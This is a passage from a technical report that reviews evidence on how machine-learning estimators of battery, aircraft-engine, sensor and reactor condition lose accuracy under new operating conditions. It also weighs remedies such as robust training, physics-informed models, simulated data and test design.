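Batteries supply more evidence than most equipment because laboratories can cycle many cells under chosen conditions. *A Hybrid State Space-Attention Architecture for Forecasting the Trajectories of Battery Degradation* (Patel, Srinivas Rao and Ayhan, 2026) compares four models on a benchmark of 22 splits across four groups of cells, each of which keeps whole ageing conditions out of training. Each model is given at most the first 100 cycles of a cell and predicts the cell's state of health (remaining capacity as a share of the original) for the rest of its life.

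| Cells | Splits | Average error in predicted health, range over the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion | 3 | 2.3 to 2.7% |
| Industrial cells from the maker CALB | 4 | 2.4 to 3.4% |
| Sodium-ion | 12 | 1.0 to 1.9% |
| Zinc-ion | 3 | 5.9 to 7.5% |

These errors were measured only in new conditions, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost when conditions changed. For the CALB cells, the errors also depend heavily on which conditions the split leaves out. Their standard deviation between splits is 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, not far below the average error.

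The percentages look small partly because a small error in health can mean a larger error in lifetime. Suppose a cell loses 20 points of health at a steady rate over 1,000 cycles. An estimate that is 2 points too high then puts the end of its life 100 cycles too late, an error of 10 per cent. Patel and colleagues also checked how well their own model ranked cells by how many cycles they lasted. The rank correlation was 0.84 for lithium-ion but only 0.59 for sodium-ion, although sodium-ion had the smallest errors in health. A low average error in health is therefore poor evidence that a model can identify the cells that will fail first.

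Studies that predict lifetime directly report much larger errors. *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (2023) suggests that one earlier collection of 169 cells may have made the task look easier than it is. The cells went through such a limited range of conditions that a single form of wear dominated, and all the capacity curves had similar shapes. The team behind the paper cycled 225 cells under a much wider range, in groups of four per condition. With the first 5 per cent of the ageing data, their error in predicted lifetime was 22 per cent. (Four cells to a condition means that the 225 cells represent only about 56 different ways of using a battery.)

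*Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols* (2025) reports a larger loss of accuracy. It tested several well-known methods on cells whose cycling imitated everyday use. One of these, from Severson and co-workers, predicts lifetime from the variance of the difference between the discharge curves of two early cycles. It had predicted cycle life well on the fast-charged cells for which they developed it. On the new cells, its average test error was 76 per cent, about the same as the 75 per cent from always guessing the average lifetime of the training cells. A version of the method with more inputs had an error of 32 per cent.

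The variance method failed because, under varied use, variance alone contained almost no information about lifetime. Even on the training cells, it was hardly better than guessing (67 per cent error against 68), so the problem was not that old coefficients were applied to new cells. More cells would not have helped, but more inputs evidently did.

In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), one of the 14 test cells fell to 90 per cent health by cycle 100, while the fastest-fading cell in the training data took 214 cycles. Every method had a larger error on this cell. The paper attributes this to the limits of the data's coverage rather than to a failure of the model. That is fair when comparing models, but the cell's owner gets a bad estimate either way. An estimator that relies on the fading rates in its training data will overestimate such a cell's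 life, which is the unsafe kind of error. Operators most need to find fast-fading cells, but most records contain few of them.

A change in battery chemistry can reduce accuracy even more. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), which mainly studies a remedy, reports that an earlier lifetime model called BatLiNet had errors of at least 50 per cent on six datasets that were small or covered ageing conditions very different from those of lithium iron phosphate cells.

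#### From the laboratory to the road

Most records of battery ageing come from laboratories. *Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* (Zhao and Træholt, 2026) compares some of these tests with data from electric cars in use. A cell in a widely used NASA dataset went through long controlled charges and discharges at nearly constant current. In the car fleet, the median distance was 137 kilometres a day, and 57 per cent of charges ended with the battery at least 95 per cent full. Battery health also varied considerably among cars with the same mileage, so mileage alone would be a poor basis for estimating it.

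Zhao and Træholt propose an index of how uneven a current profile is. It is 0.70 for the NASA test, 0.64 for a laboratory test with long phases of charging, discharging and rest, 2.9 for each of two laboratory tests that imitate driving, and 0.63 for the fleet. The fleet's value comes from one charging session, and charging tends to be smooth, so it doesn't measure how those cars drove. It is therefore not evidence that the tests that imitate driving resemble real use least. A charging session from another car, in which the charger made repeated adjustments, had an index of 2.3.

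None of this measures the error of an estimator. That would take cars whose true capacity somebody had measured separately.

### Aircraft engines

Published accuracy figures for engine life mostly measure something narrower than how well an estimator holds up in new conditions. C-MAPSS, the older of the two standard datasets, consists of simulated engines in four subsets. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) lists these subsets to compare ways of adapting an estimator.

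| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 |

Each subset has its own test engines. Training and testing within FD001 therefore measures the error on new engines, but under the same operating condition and with the same kind of fault as in training. Training on FD001 and testing on FD004 would change both the operating conditions and the faults, so a single error figure could not separate their effects.

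In the newer dataset, N-CMAPSS, which uses recorded flight profiles, simulated wear depends on how the engine has flown, as Cheng and Miao explain. The number of flights left must therefore depend on flights that have not happened yet. A hypothetical engine that can take 20 more units of wear has 50 flights left if its present routes add 0.4 units per flight, but only 25 if the airline moves it to hotter routes that add 0.8. Because the move changes how sensor readings relate to flights left, an estimator trained on the old routes could estimate the engine's present wear perfectly and still predict 50 flights, an unsafe overestimate of 25.

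Subtracting one paper's N-CMAPSS error from another's is also an unreliable way to measure lost accuracy, because the difference could come from the flight stage used, how the data were thinned or the cap on remaining life. Cheng and Miao want researchers to fix these choices as explicit benchmark settings because they affect the results.

### Virtual sensors with a faulty input

Brandt and colleagues' MUVIS collection covers six fields, from air pollution and heart rate to race cars and a simulated chemical plant. They tuned six kinds of model on each dataset and found no significant difference between them overall, though the best model varied by dataset. The typical error ranged from 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points for a battery's state of charge and from 2.4 to 3.8 degrees for a car tyre's temperature.

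The published errors were measured under normal conditions, on held-out parts of the same datasets used for training. The race-car data come from three recording sessions with different combinations of car and track, but the benchmark treats each session as a separate problem. The published figures therefore don't show how much accuracy is lost when an estimator trained on one session is tested on another.

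*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark, changes the conditions by corrupting the inputs. It simulates ten kinds of sensor failure, such as a constant offset, a slow drift, noise, or a reading stuck at one value. It applies each failure to one input at a time at 20 levels of severity and averages the resulting errors. At full severity, an offset is three standard deviations of the normal signal. The battery or tyre itself behaves as before, but the same readings now go with a different true value, so this is another case in which the relation between the readings and the true value changes.

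The table compares an ensemble of decision trees (XGBoost) with a convolutional network (ModernTCN), which was the most accurate model on most of the undamaged data. The last column is derived from the ratios in the paper.

| Target | Model | Error with healthy sensors | Average error with one faulty sensor | Error of always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery state of charge (percentage points) | Decision trees | 2.5 | 5 | about 24 |
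| | Convolutional network | 0.9 | 8 | about 24 |
| Tyre temperature (degrees) | Decision trees | 3.7 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| | Convolutional network | 2.4 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Chemical concentration (units of the dataset) | Decision trees | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| | Convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.058 | 0.067 |

In estimating tyre temperature, the network had the lowest error of the six standard models while the sensors worked. Once a sensor failed, it had the highest error of the six and did worse than guessing the same temperature every time. Someone choosing a model by its ordinary test error would therefore have picked the one that handled sensor failure worst.

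Five of the six standard models lost no more than 1 per cent of their accuracy on the chemical plant data, while every model's error at least doubled on the battery data. The plant estimators had little accuracy to lose, because they were only about a quarter better than guessing before conditions changed. They also had 33 inputs, against seven for the battery, which makes any single input less important. A battery estimator whose error has doubled from 2.5 to 5 points is still far more useful, relative to guessing, than a plant estimator whose error has hardly changed.

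Stuck sensors did the most damage, raising errors to an average of 1.9 times the normal level across models. The mildest failure, a partial clipping of extreme readings, raised them by about 7 per cent. Every model did worse than guessing the average on at least one combination of fault and sensor. On the tyre data, four of the six standard models did so at the lowest severity tested. But with a stuck sensor, the estimator loses the signal completely even at low severity, because the reading sticks near its normal average.

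Real failures could be worse than the averages suggest. Researchers constructed four of the seven battery inputs to supplement measurements of current, voltage and temperature. If a car's software calculates such inputs from the voltage reading, a faulty voltage sensor will corrupt several inputs at once, but Brandt and colleagues always left the other inputs clean when they corrupted one. Their average error also counts overestimates and underestimates of charge equally, though an overestimate is dangerous on the road and an underestimate is dangerous while charging. A battery's voltage generally rises with its charge, so a voltage sensor that reads too high would probably cause an overestimate, and one that reads too low would probably cause an underestimate.

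### Where accuracy held

Several battery studies report very small errors in conditions that were new in some respect. *Deep learning for state estimation of commercial sodium-ion batteries* (2025) trained a model on cells at 0, 25 and 45 °C and tested it on three cells at 35 °C, where the largest error in estimated battery health was 0.67 per cent. *StateFormer* (2026) trained on simulated cells at 25 to 35 °C and tested at 40 and 45 °C, with errors of about 0.02 per cent. *C2L-Net* (2026) estimated state of charge at fixed temperatures on drive cycles not used in training, with an average error of 0.41 per cent at 45 °C.

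Only one thing changed in each of these cases. The cell type and test method stayed the same, as did the simulator for *StateFormer*. Where the temperature changed, the new temperature was within 10 degrees of the nearest training temperature. The sodium-ion model also received the temperature as an input, so it could account for the change. The Hydro-Québec sensor did much worse, and none of its inputs recorded the differences between the two machines. This fits the distinction between a covariate shift and a changed relation, but a handful of studies with different models and targets can't prove that this distinction fully explains the results.

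The loss of accuracy also depends on which conditions are left out of training. In the sodium-ion data, cells at low temperatures lose health within far fewer cycles than warm ones. The temperature left out, 35 °C, lies between two training temperatures in the warm part of the range. If the cells at 0 °C had been left out instead, the model would have had to predict a much faster decline than any it had seen.

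Even where accuracy held on average, individual errors could be large. The largest error of *C2L-Net* at 45 °C was 2.5 per cent, six times its average. An older type of recurrent network had almost the same average, 0.42 per cent, but its largest error was 3.8 per cent. A controller that has to stop before the battery is empty needs a margin for the largest error, so it would need a larger margin with the older network.

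### How new were the new conditions?

Some tests of new conditions change less than they appear to. *Fractional Differential Equation Physics-Informed Neural Network* (2025) describes five experiments meant to show that a model generalises across drive cycles and temperatures, but training and testing cover the same four temperatures, from −20 to 10 °C, so only the drive cycles differ. *Residual-Corrected Equivalent-Circuit Model with Universal Differential Equations for Robust Battery Voltage Prediction* (2026) uses a stricter design, training a model on one drive cycle at 25 °C and applying it unchanged down to −20 °C.

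*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review of research that builds physical knowledge into models of wear and failure, concludes that most of the evidence for generalisation comes from conditions within the training distribution. Researchers almost never test directly outside it. The review also notes that some teams add simulated data from a wider range of conditions to the training set. Good results in "new" conditions may then show only that the training data already covered them.

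Simulation makes it easy to test estimators in conditions that nobody has recorded, and it can reveal failures. *Data-Driven Surrogate-Model for Real-Time Loads Prediction in Floating Wind Farms* (2026) tested its estimator of the loads on floating turbines in a condition far from the training data. One version used a second model to correct the first model's errors. This version lost accuracy in the new condition, most of all for blade loads, because the corrections came from familiar conditions and did not suit the new one. A plain neural network without the correction held up better.

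A good result in simulation deserves less trust than a bad one because the same equations generate the training and test data. Simulations also leave out the hidden differences that make estimates less accurate on real machines, such as a replaced sensor or an unusual batch of cells, unless someone programs them in. The 0.02 per cent error of *StateFormer* is best read as evidence that the network learned how its simulator responds to temperature.

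Tests on real equipment have the opposite weakness, because they usually involve very few independent units. The Hydro-Québec result, for example, comes from one additional machine, and the sodium-ion result at 35 °C comes from three cells. If those three were a random sample of all such cells, errors as small as theirs would turn up in all three about one time in 20 even if 63 per cent of cells would have larger errors. Bringing that 63 per cent down to 5 would require 59 cells, all with errors that small.

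## What can training do with the same record?

The easiest remedy keeps the record as it is and changes only how the engineer fits the estimator. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all rows, so common conditions count most. Remedies that add physical knowledge or new data can achieve more, but only where that knowledge or data also hold in the new conditions.

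### Training on groups of cycles

Divide the record into groups, such as cycles, seasons or operating modes, and let R_g(f) be the average error of an estimator f on group g. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) looks for the f that minimises

max R_g(f), taken over all groups g.

Suppose reactor estimator A has an error of 1 per cent in steady running and 6 per cent when the plant follows demand, while estimator B has errors of 2 and 3 per cent. If 95 per cent of the rows come from steady running, A averages 1.25 per cent and B 2.05 per cent, so ordinary training selects A. Group DRO selects B because its worst error is 3 per cent, compared with 6 for A. If the plant follows demand half the time in its next cycle, A's average error rises to 3.5 per cent and B's to 2.5 per cent.

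The average error on any mixture of the recorded groups is at most the error on the worst group. Group DRO therefore protects against any change in the proportions of familiar conditions, as long as each group's error stays the same. It gives no such protection against conditions missing from the record.

The engineer has to supply the group labels. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested the method on a classification task while varying the mix of groups. Accuracy in the worst group was below 10 per cent with ordinary training, 40 to 45 per cent with Group DRO, and 60 to 63 per cent with the paper's own variant, which also allows for uncertainty about the data within each group.

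Some versions need no labels and concentrate on whichever rows have the largest errors. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests three of them on five datasets. A plain network scored 72.1 on average and 44.7 in the worst group. The robust versions scored 69 to 70 on average and 43.2 to 47.8 in the worst group. Decision trees with ordinary training scored 46.0 in the worst group, better than two of the three robust versions. Equipment records add another difficulty, because the rows with the largest errors may be those where a sensor was wrong.

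#### Looking for relations that stay constant

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed in 2019, looks for an estimator that relies only on relations that are the same in every group. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) recalls that its inventors had in mind data from different places, times or experimental conditions, so operating cycles are natural candidates for the groups. The practical version minimises

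Σ [ R_g(f) + λ · (slope of R_g(w·f) at w = 1)² ], summed over the groups.

Here w multiplies every estimate. The slope is zero in a group if scaling all the estimates slightly up or down would not reduce the error there. An estimator that relies on a relation whose strength varies between cycles will tend to overreact in some cycles and underreact in others, and the second term penalises it for both. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

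Risk extrapolation, a simpler related method, adds a penalty on the variance of the group errors. One drawback is that training can reduce this variance by increasing the error on groups where it was low.

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out that such methods all depend on differences between the recorded groups. IRM can reject a misleading relation only if that relation varied somewhere in the record. In the motor example, the pump speed matched the load in every cycle, so IRM would give all four models the same penalty.

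#### Comparisons with ordinary training

By 2020 there were many such methods, most tested under different rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing a model's settings. On it, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods. The paper also argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because an engineer has no target values from the new conditions to guide the choice.

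One DomainBed task closely resembles the problem IRM was meant to solve. The estimator sorts digits into two classes, and the digits' colour matches the class 90 per cent of the time in one training group and 80 per cent in the other. In the test group, the colour usually indicates the wrong class. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracies on the test group of 21.1 per cent for ordinary training, 21.5 for IRM and 21.2 for Group DRO. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The paper's own method reached 59.9 per cent.

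DomainBed consists of image tasks, but later comparisons on other data mostly had similar results. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) summarises two of them. One found that none of 13 methods consistently beat ordinary training on data that changed over time. The other found that robust methods gave no consistent improvement on tabular data. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that adding unlabelled data from the new conditions also often failed to help.

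*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) tested numerical estimates, which are closer to this report's subject. Two of its datasets cover the power a cargo ship needs, in new conditions that differ from the training data in wind speed and date. The third covers air temperature in new climates and at later dates. The table gives average errors in the new conditions and their spread over repeated runs.

| Training method | Simulated ship (kW) | Real ship (kW) | Air temperature (°C) |
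|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 932 ± 16 | 1,576 ± 133 | 1.741 ± 0.008 |
| Group DRO | 934 ± 15 | 1,784 ± 63 | 1.734 ± 0.016 |
| IRM | 934 ± 20 | 1,782 ± 168 | 1.737 ± 0.016 |
| Risk extrapolation | 1,094 ± 99 | 1,628 ± 49 | 1.739 ± 0.003 |

On the real ship, ordinary training had an error of 996 kW in familiar conditions, and the new conditions raised it by 58 per cent. Neither Group DRO nor IRM reduced that increase. A variant of IRM that also limits how much information the network keeps had the lowest error of all ten methods on the real ship (1,531 kW) but the highest on the simulated one (1,136 kW).

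An added penalty can even do harm. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that training to satisfy the penalty as well may leave a larger error on the record, and that this carries over to the new conditions. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only to the extent that doing so doesn't increase the ordinary error.

The most recent comparison on machinery is more encouraging. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify motor faults from vibration and sound, leaving out one of four operating conditions each time. Ordinary training averaged 69.9 per cent correct on the omitted condition, and the best of eight specialised methods averaged 78.2 per cent. That method adds extra tasks during training, such as reconstructing one signal from the other. The comparison did not include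 Group DRO or IRM.

A network trained on data from the missing condition was right 99.9 per cent of the time. The best specialised method's gain of eight points is useful, but it closed little more than a quarter of the gap to that network. The method that came last on motors was one of the best at recognising activities in kitchen videos, so a method's good result in one field is a poor reason to choose it for another.

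### Adding physical knowledge

A hypothetical battery cell has lost 0.4√n per cent of its capacity after n cycles. Loss grows roughly this way when a film slowly thickens on an electrode. The record ends at cycle 400, when the loss is 8 per cent. At cycle 1,600 the true loss will be 16 per cent, but a network whose output levels off beyond the record will still predict 8 per cent.

#### Physics in the training objective

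A physics-informed loss adds a penalty for breaking a known equation:

average of (estimate − target)² over the recorded rows + λ · average of r² over chosen points.

For this cell, the loss L multiplied by its rate of growth per cycle always equals 0.08, so r is L · dL/dn − 0.08. The chosen points need no measured targets, so an engineer can place them at cycles 1,000 and 1,600 to let the equation influence the estimate beyond the record. If all the points lie before cycle 400, the penalty has little effect on the estimate for later cycles.

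The penalty pushes the estimate toward satisfying the equation but does not guarantee that it will. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, the 2026 review of 212 studies, notes that these penalties apply only at a finite set of points. Most teams also fix the penalty's weight, λ, or tune it by trial and error, and a poor choice can produce a model that fits the data but not the physics, or the reverse.

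*Spatio-temporal Attention-based Hidden Physics-informed Neural Network for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2024) tests its network on C-MAPSS, the older simulated engine dataset. The network's root-mean-square error averaged 11.5 flights over the four subsets, against 13.3 for the best of six other methods. On the simplest subset, another method was slightly better. The figures for the other six methods come from other groups' publications, so the improvement could be due to the network design or the tuning instead of the physics.

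The equations in a physics-informed model are sometimes estimated from the same record used to train it. Nagaraj and Hickok (2024), in *Physics Informed Machine Learning (PIML) methods for estimating the remaining useful lifetime*, found no published laws for C-MAPSS, so they first estimated governing equations from the sensor data. Such equations may make a model simpler and less sensitive to noise, but they add no outside knowledge of conditions the engines never met. In those conditions, the form of the equations is as much a guess as the form a network learns.

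#### Learning only the correction

A hybrid model of the common residual type starts from a physical model b(x) and trains a network g(x) on what the physical model gets wrong:

estimate = b(x) + g(x), where g is fitted to y − b(x).

Suppose the engineer's physical model of the cell predicts a loss of 0.3√n, which has the right form but too small a coefficient. By cycle 400, the network has learned to add 2 points. Another engineer assumes that loss grows linearly, as 0.02n. This happens to be exactly right at cycle 400, so the correction there is zero. For simplicity, assume each correction stays at its last value beyond the record.

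| Model | Estimated loss at cycle 400 | Estimated loss at cycle 1,600 | Error at cycle 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 8% | 8% | 8 points too low |
| Correct form, wrong coefficient, plus correction | 8% | 14% | 2 points too low |
| Wrong form plus correction | 8% | 32% | 16 points too high |

The plain network and the two hybrids can all fit the record perfectly. In the hybrids, the network corrects whatever the physical model gets wrong on the record. At cycle 1,600, the hybrid with the right form has a quarter of the plain network's error, and the hybrid with the wrong form has twice the plain network's error.

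In this case, assuming the wrong form leads to early replacement, which only costs money. If a cell instead faded in a straight line and the engineer assumed a square root, the model would predict the 20 per cent loss at cycle 2,500, but it would happen at cycle 1,000.

A reactor study shows a similar effect in measured data. In a water-cooled reactor, critical heat flux is the heat flow at which boiling suddenly stops cooling the fuel rod properly. Most measurements come from single heated tubes, but reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods with water flowing between them. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) trained networks on about 24,000 tube measurements and applied them unchanged to 4,863 bundle tests. Some networks estimated critical heat flux directly, while others corrected estimates from either a widely used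 lookup table or an older formula called Bowring. One version of each type also used the channel's heated length as an input. The table gives median errors in per cent.

| Model | Tubes | Bundles | Tubes, with heated length | Bundles, with heated length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table alone | 11.9 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Bowring formula alone | 32.5 | 36.9 | – | – |
| Network alone | 7.6 | 20.2 | 5.4 | 18.3 |
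| Network correcting the lookup table | 6.9 | 15.5 | 5.1 | 21.8 |
| Network correcting Bowring | 7.7 | 28.7 | 5.5 | 20.6 |

Without the heated length, the plain network and the network correcting the Bowring formula were almost equally accurate on tubes. On bundles, correcting Bowring, a poor formula, gave much worse results than the plain network, while correcting the better lookup table gave much better ones. But a better starting model did not always help. When the networks also received the heated length, the one correcting the lookup table was the most accurate of the three on tubes and the least accurate on bundles.

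Part of the difficulty is that one input, the diameter, is defined differently for tubes and bundles. For a tube it is the width, but for a bundle the engineer calculates an equivalent diameter from the space between the rods. In a third of the bundle cases, this diameter was larger than that of any tube in the training data. All the models tended to put the limit too low, which is the safe direction, but the best hybrid was still wrong by more than 25 per cent in 29 per cent of cases. The bundle errors also include those of the program that calculated the local flow.

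For batteries, *Residual-Corrected Equivalent-Circuit Model with Universal Differential Equations for Robust Battery Voltage Prediction* puts the learned correction inside a simple circuit model:

V = OCV(z) − R₀·I − V₁
dV₁/dt = −V₁/(R₁C₁) + I/C₁ + f(V₁, I, z, T).

V is the cell's voltage, I the current, z the state of charge and T the temperature. OCV is the cell's resting voltage at that charge, and V₁ is a voltage drop that builds up and fades over about 15 seconds. The network f corrects only how V₁ changes. Under the training conditions, the hybrid's average error was 48 per cent lower than that of a recurrent network with no physics. Its error also varied much less between repeated trainings, with a relative spread of 0.44 per cent instead of 6.2 per cent.

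The hybrid was also the most accurate model at −20 °C and on new drive cycles, ahead of both the recurrent network and the circuit alone. The circuit gives it a better starting point at −20 °C, but the circuit's resistances are constants fitted at 25 °C, and a real cell's resistance rises in the cold. Only the network f receives the temperature, and its training data included no cold cells.

Oktavian and colleagues' reactor model gives a similar three-way comparison. The average error in local power was 4.2 per cent for the fast simulation, 3.1 per cent for a network alone and 1.8 per cent for the corrected simulation. The largest errors were 34, 132 and 32 per cent respectively, so the physical model prevented some absurd estimates. All these figures are for familiar conditions.

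Physical knowledge also helps when data are scarce. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that hybrids and a plain network had almost the same average error, below 2 per cent, when trained on 80 per cent of the data. With only nine training points, the plain network's average error rose to 35 per cent, and the hybrids did considerably better. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) reports that earlier hybrid engine models gave useful predictions further ahead and needed less training data.

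#### Built-in limits

Some physical knowledge is only qualitative, such as the fact that wear doesn't normally reverse. An engineer can build this into the network by making it output the wear added in each cycle, forcing that number to be zero or more, and adding up the results. The estimated wear can then never fall, whatever the inputs. A softer version penalizes the network during training whenever its estimate falls.

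If the estimate for the invented cell is right at cycle 400, this limit guarantees an estimated loss of at least 8 per cent at cycle 1,600. The estimate therefore can't return towards the average of the record, but 8 per cent and 80 per cent both satisfy the limit. The 2026 review describes monotonicity as a weak constraint that is easy to transfer between kinds of equipment. A curve can obey it at every step and still miss the point late in life when a battery begins to fade quickly.

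The limit also has to apply to wear rather than to remaining life. An engine's wear only grows between repairs, but the number of flights it has left can rise if the airline moves it to gentler routes. A model that never allows remaining life to increase would then reject a correct estimate. This error is usually on the safe side, but it removes one of the reasons for estimating remaining life from actual use.

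### Adding data

Measuring the target in the new conditions would solve much of the problem. But in many applications, labelled data from all possible future conditions is too expensive or impossible to obtain, according to *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025), a review of learned models for machine health. Engineers therefore look for substitutes or try to identify the few measurements that would help most.

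#### Simulated rows

A simulator can produce rows for temperatures and loads at which the equipment has never run. Teams usually mix these rows with the real record, or train on simulated rows first and then on real ones. Less often, they train a second model on real data to correct the first. After training, the estimator runs without the simulator, so nothing in operation checks that its output is still physically consistent.

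Simulated data repeat the simulator's assumptions. If the battery engineer who believed in straight-line fading simulated 10,000 cells that way, the network would learn to predict 32 per cent loss at cycle 1,600, and the simulated data would support that prediction. Random variation between the simulated cells prepares the network only for the kinds of variation the engineer thought of. In *StateFormer*, for example, each cell has a random quality factor that makes its ageing reactions faster or slower, but a cell that ages by a mechanism missing from the simulator would still be unlike any in the training data.

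#### Deliberate test runs

Real measurements avoid that problem, and good experimental design can get a lot of information from a few of them. Suppose a quantity varies linearly with temperature and the engineer can take ten equally noisy measurements. Taking five at 0 °C and five at 45 °C determines the slope about seven times as precisely as spreading all ten evenly between 20 and 30 °C. Measurements at only two temperatures can't show whether the relationship is curved, so a sensible plan also includes a temperature in the middle. *Deep learning for state estimation of commercial sodium-ion batteries* used three training temperatures arranged this way.

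With several inputs, a common rule, D-optimality, is to choose the runs that maximise the determinant of XᵀX, where each row of X contains a 1 and the input settings of one run. If two inputs always moved together, as the motor's load and pump speed did, the determinant is zero however long the record is. Adding one run that departs from this pattern makes it positive. The rule assumes that the engineer has the right form of model, so some runs are worth reserving to check that form.

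An estimator built on a physical model still needs informative tests. Nozarijouybari and Fathy optimised the test used to fit a battery circuit model that includes a learned part. *Residual-Corrected Equivalent-Circuit Model* cites their work and concludes that the choice of test remained critical.

#### Sister units

If several similar machines have records, the engineer can train one estimator on all of them. *Operator-Theoretic Joint Estimation of Aging-Aware State of Charge* (2025) does this for batteries by minimising

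(1/B) · Σ (average error over the cycles of battery b), summed over B batteries.

The method weights each battery equally, so one with 2,000 recorded cycles doesn't outweigh one with 200. It assumes that a new battery comes from the same population as the old ones. What the estimator can learn about differences between batteries depends on B, the number of batteries. The equivalent number for Hydro-Québec's temperature sensor was one.

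#### Pretrained models

A large pretrained model extends the same idea to thousands of unrelated records. Its developers train it once, and the engineer then adapts it or uses it as it is. *Large Models for Battery Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review, describes such models as a general foundation for new battery chemistries and temperatures. In some of the work it covers, researchers convert battery measurements into text so that one language model can estimate charge or health for several chemistries.

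Changing the format of the data does not remove a distribution shift. Pretraining can help only if the earlier data contain relations that also hold for the new battery, and general time series may contain few of these. A good result is also hard to interpret if the pretraining data may have included the test battery or closely related ones.

*BatteryMFormer* (2026) uses a suitable test, in which models predict ageing under conditions kept entirely out of training. It includes TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model from Google. But TimesFM uses only past health values, while most of the other models also receive voltage and current. A difference in error between TimesFM and those models would therefore reflect the inputs as well as the pretraining.

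#### A few new labels

A few target values from the new conditions can correct a constant offset. Suppose an estimator reads 6 K too high on a second generator, with a random scatter of 2 K. An engineer measures the true temperature four times and subtracts the average error from later estimates. If the four errors are independent, the uncertainty in that correction is 2/√4 = 1 K. But if the offset grows with load, a correction measured at low load will be too small at full load, where overheating is most likely.

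Larger changes require retraining some of the model. One common method starts from the old coefficients θ₀ and minimises

error on the new rows + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

so that a handful of rows cannot move the coefficients θ far without good reason. A large λ protects what the model learned from the record, which is useful if most of it still applies and harmful if the relation has changed.

Dong and colleagues' motor data suggest how much labels can help. In the hardest operating condition, the best specialised method correctly identified 51 per cent of the faults without any data from that condition, while the network trained on the condition itself identified 99.8 per cent. That network had far more than a few labels, so its score is the most an engineer could hope to reach through adaptation.

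### Does the gain come from physics or from coverage?

Most of the 212 studies in the 2026 review report that adding physics improved accuracy, but according to the review, the evidence often can't show why. Where simulated rows widened the training coverage, the wider coverage alone could explain the gain. Many studies also compare an elaborate physics-informed model with a much simpler one. Only a minority remove the physics and leave everything else unchanged.

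Wider coverage helps an operator whatever the method is called. But if the benefit comes from coverage, there is little reason to expect it beyond the simulated range, whereas a benefit that comes from a correct physical form may hold there too.

A controlled comparison would train four models with equally large networks and the same amount of tuning:

| | Real record only | Real record plus simulated rows |
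|---|---|---|
| No physics in the model | A | B |
| Physics in the model | C | D |

The engineer would test all four models on real measurements from withheld conditions, some inside the simulated range and some outside it. The improvement from A to B measures the effect of adding simulated rows, and the improvement from A to C measures the effect of the physical form with the data unchanged. If D is no better than B, the physical form adds nothing once the simulation has widened the coverage. A fifth model, trained with as many simulated rows as B but only from conditions already in the record, would show how much of B's improvement comes from wider coverage and how much from having more rows.

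The physical model must not be fitted to the test data either. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* describes a study in which researchers fitted the constants in two material-fatigue laws to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. This gave the physics-informed model information from the test set that the ordinary network lacked.

*PiDDM* (2026) meets part of this standard. It compares its physics-informed battery model with a plain network and an existing physics-informed network on the same 43 training batteries and 12 test batteries. In a separate experiment, it tests extrapolation by leaving the last tenth of the data out of training. But all six ways of cycling the batteries appear in both the training and the test group. Leaving each of the six out of training in turn would test the models on new operating conditions with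 the same data.

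## How is the operating envelope described, and how is coverage of it measured?

To find which conditions are missing from a record, an engineer needs to compare it with a written operational design domain (ODD). Car makers developed the idea for automated driving, and aviation has since adapted it. Europe's aviation regulator sets objectives for writing an ODD, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no official guidelines for meeting them.

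### Parameters, ranges and dependencies

The simplest operational design domain (ODD) is a table of ranges. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a system that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. It describes the aircraft's position and attitude with six numbers.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
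| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Ranges alone can admit combinations that never occur, so an ODD must also specify the dependencies between parameters. For example, a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) observe that some ranges are fairly obvious, but that dependencies involving something as complex as weather are almost impossible to write down in advance.

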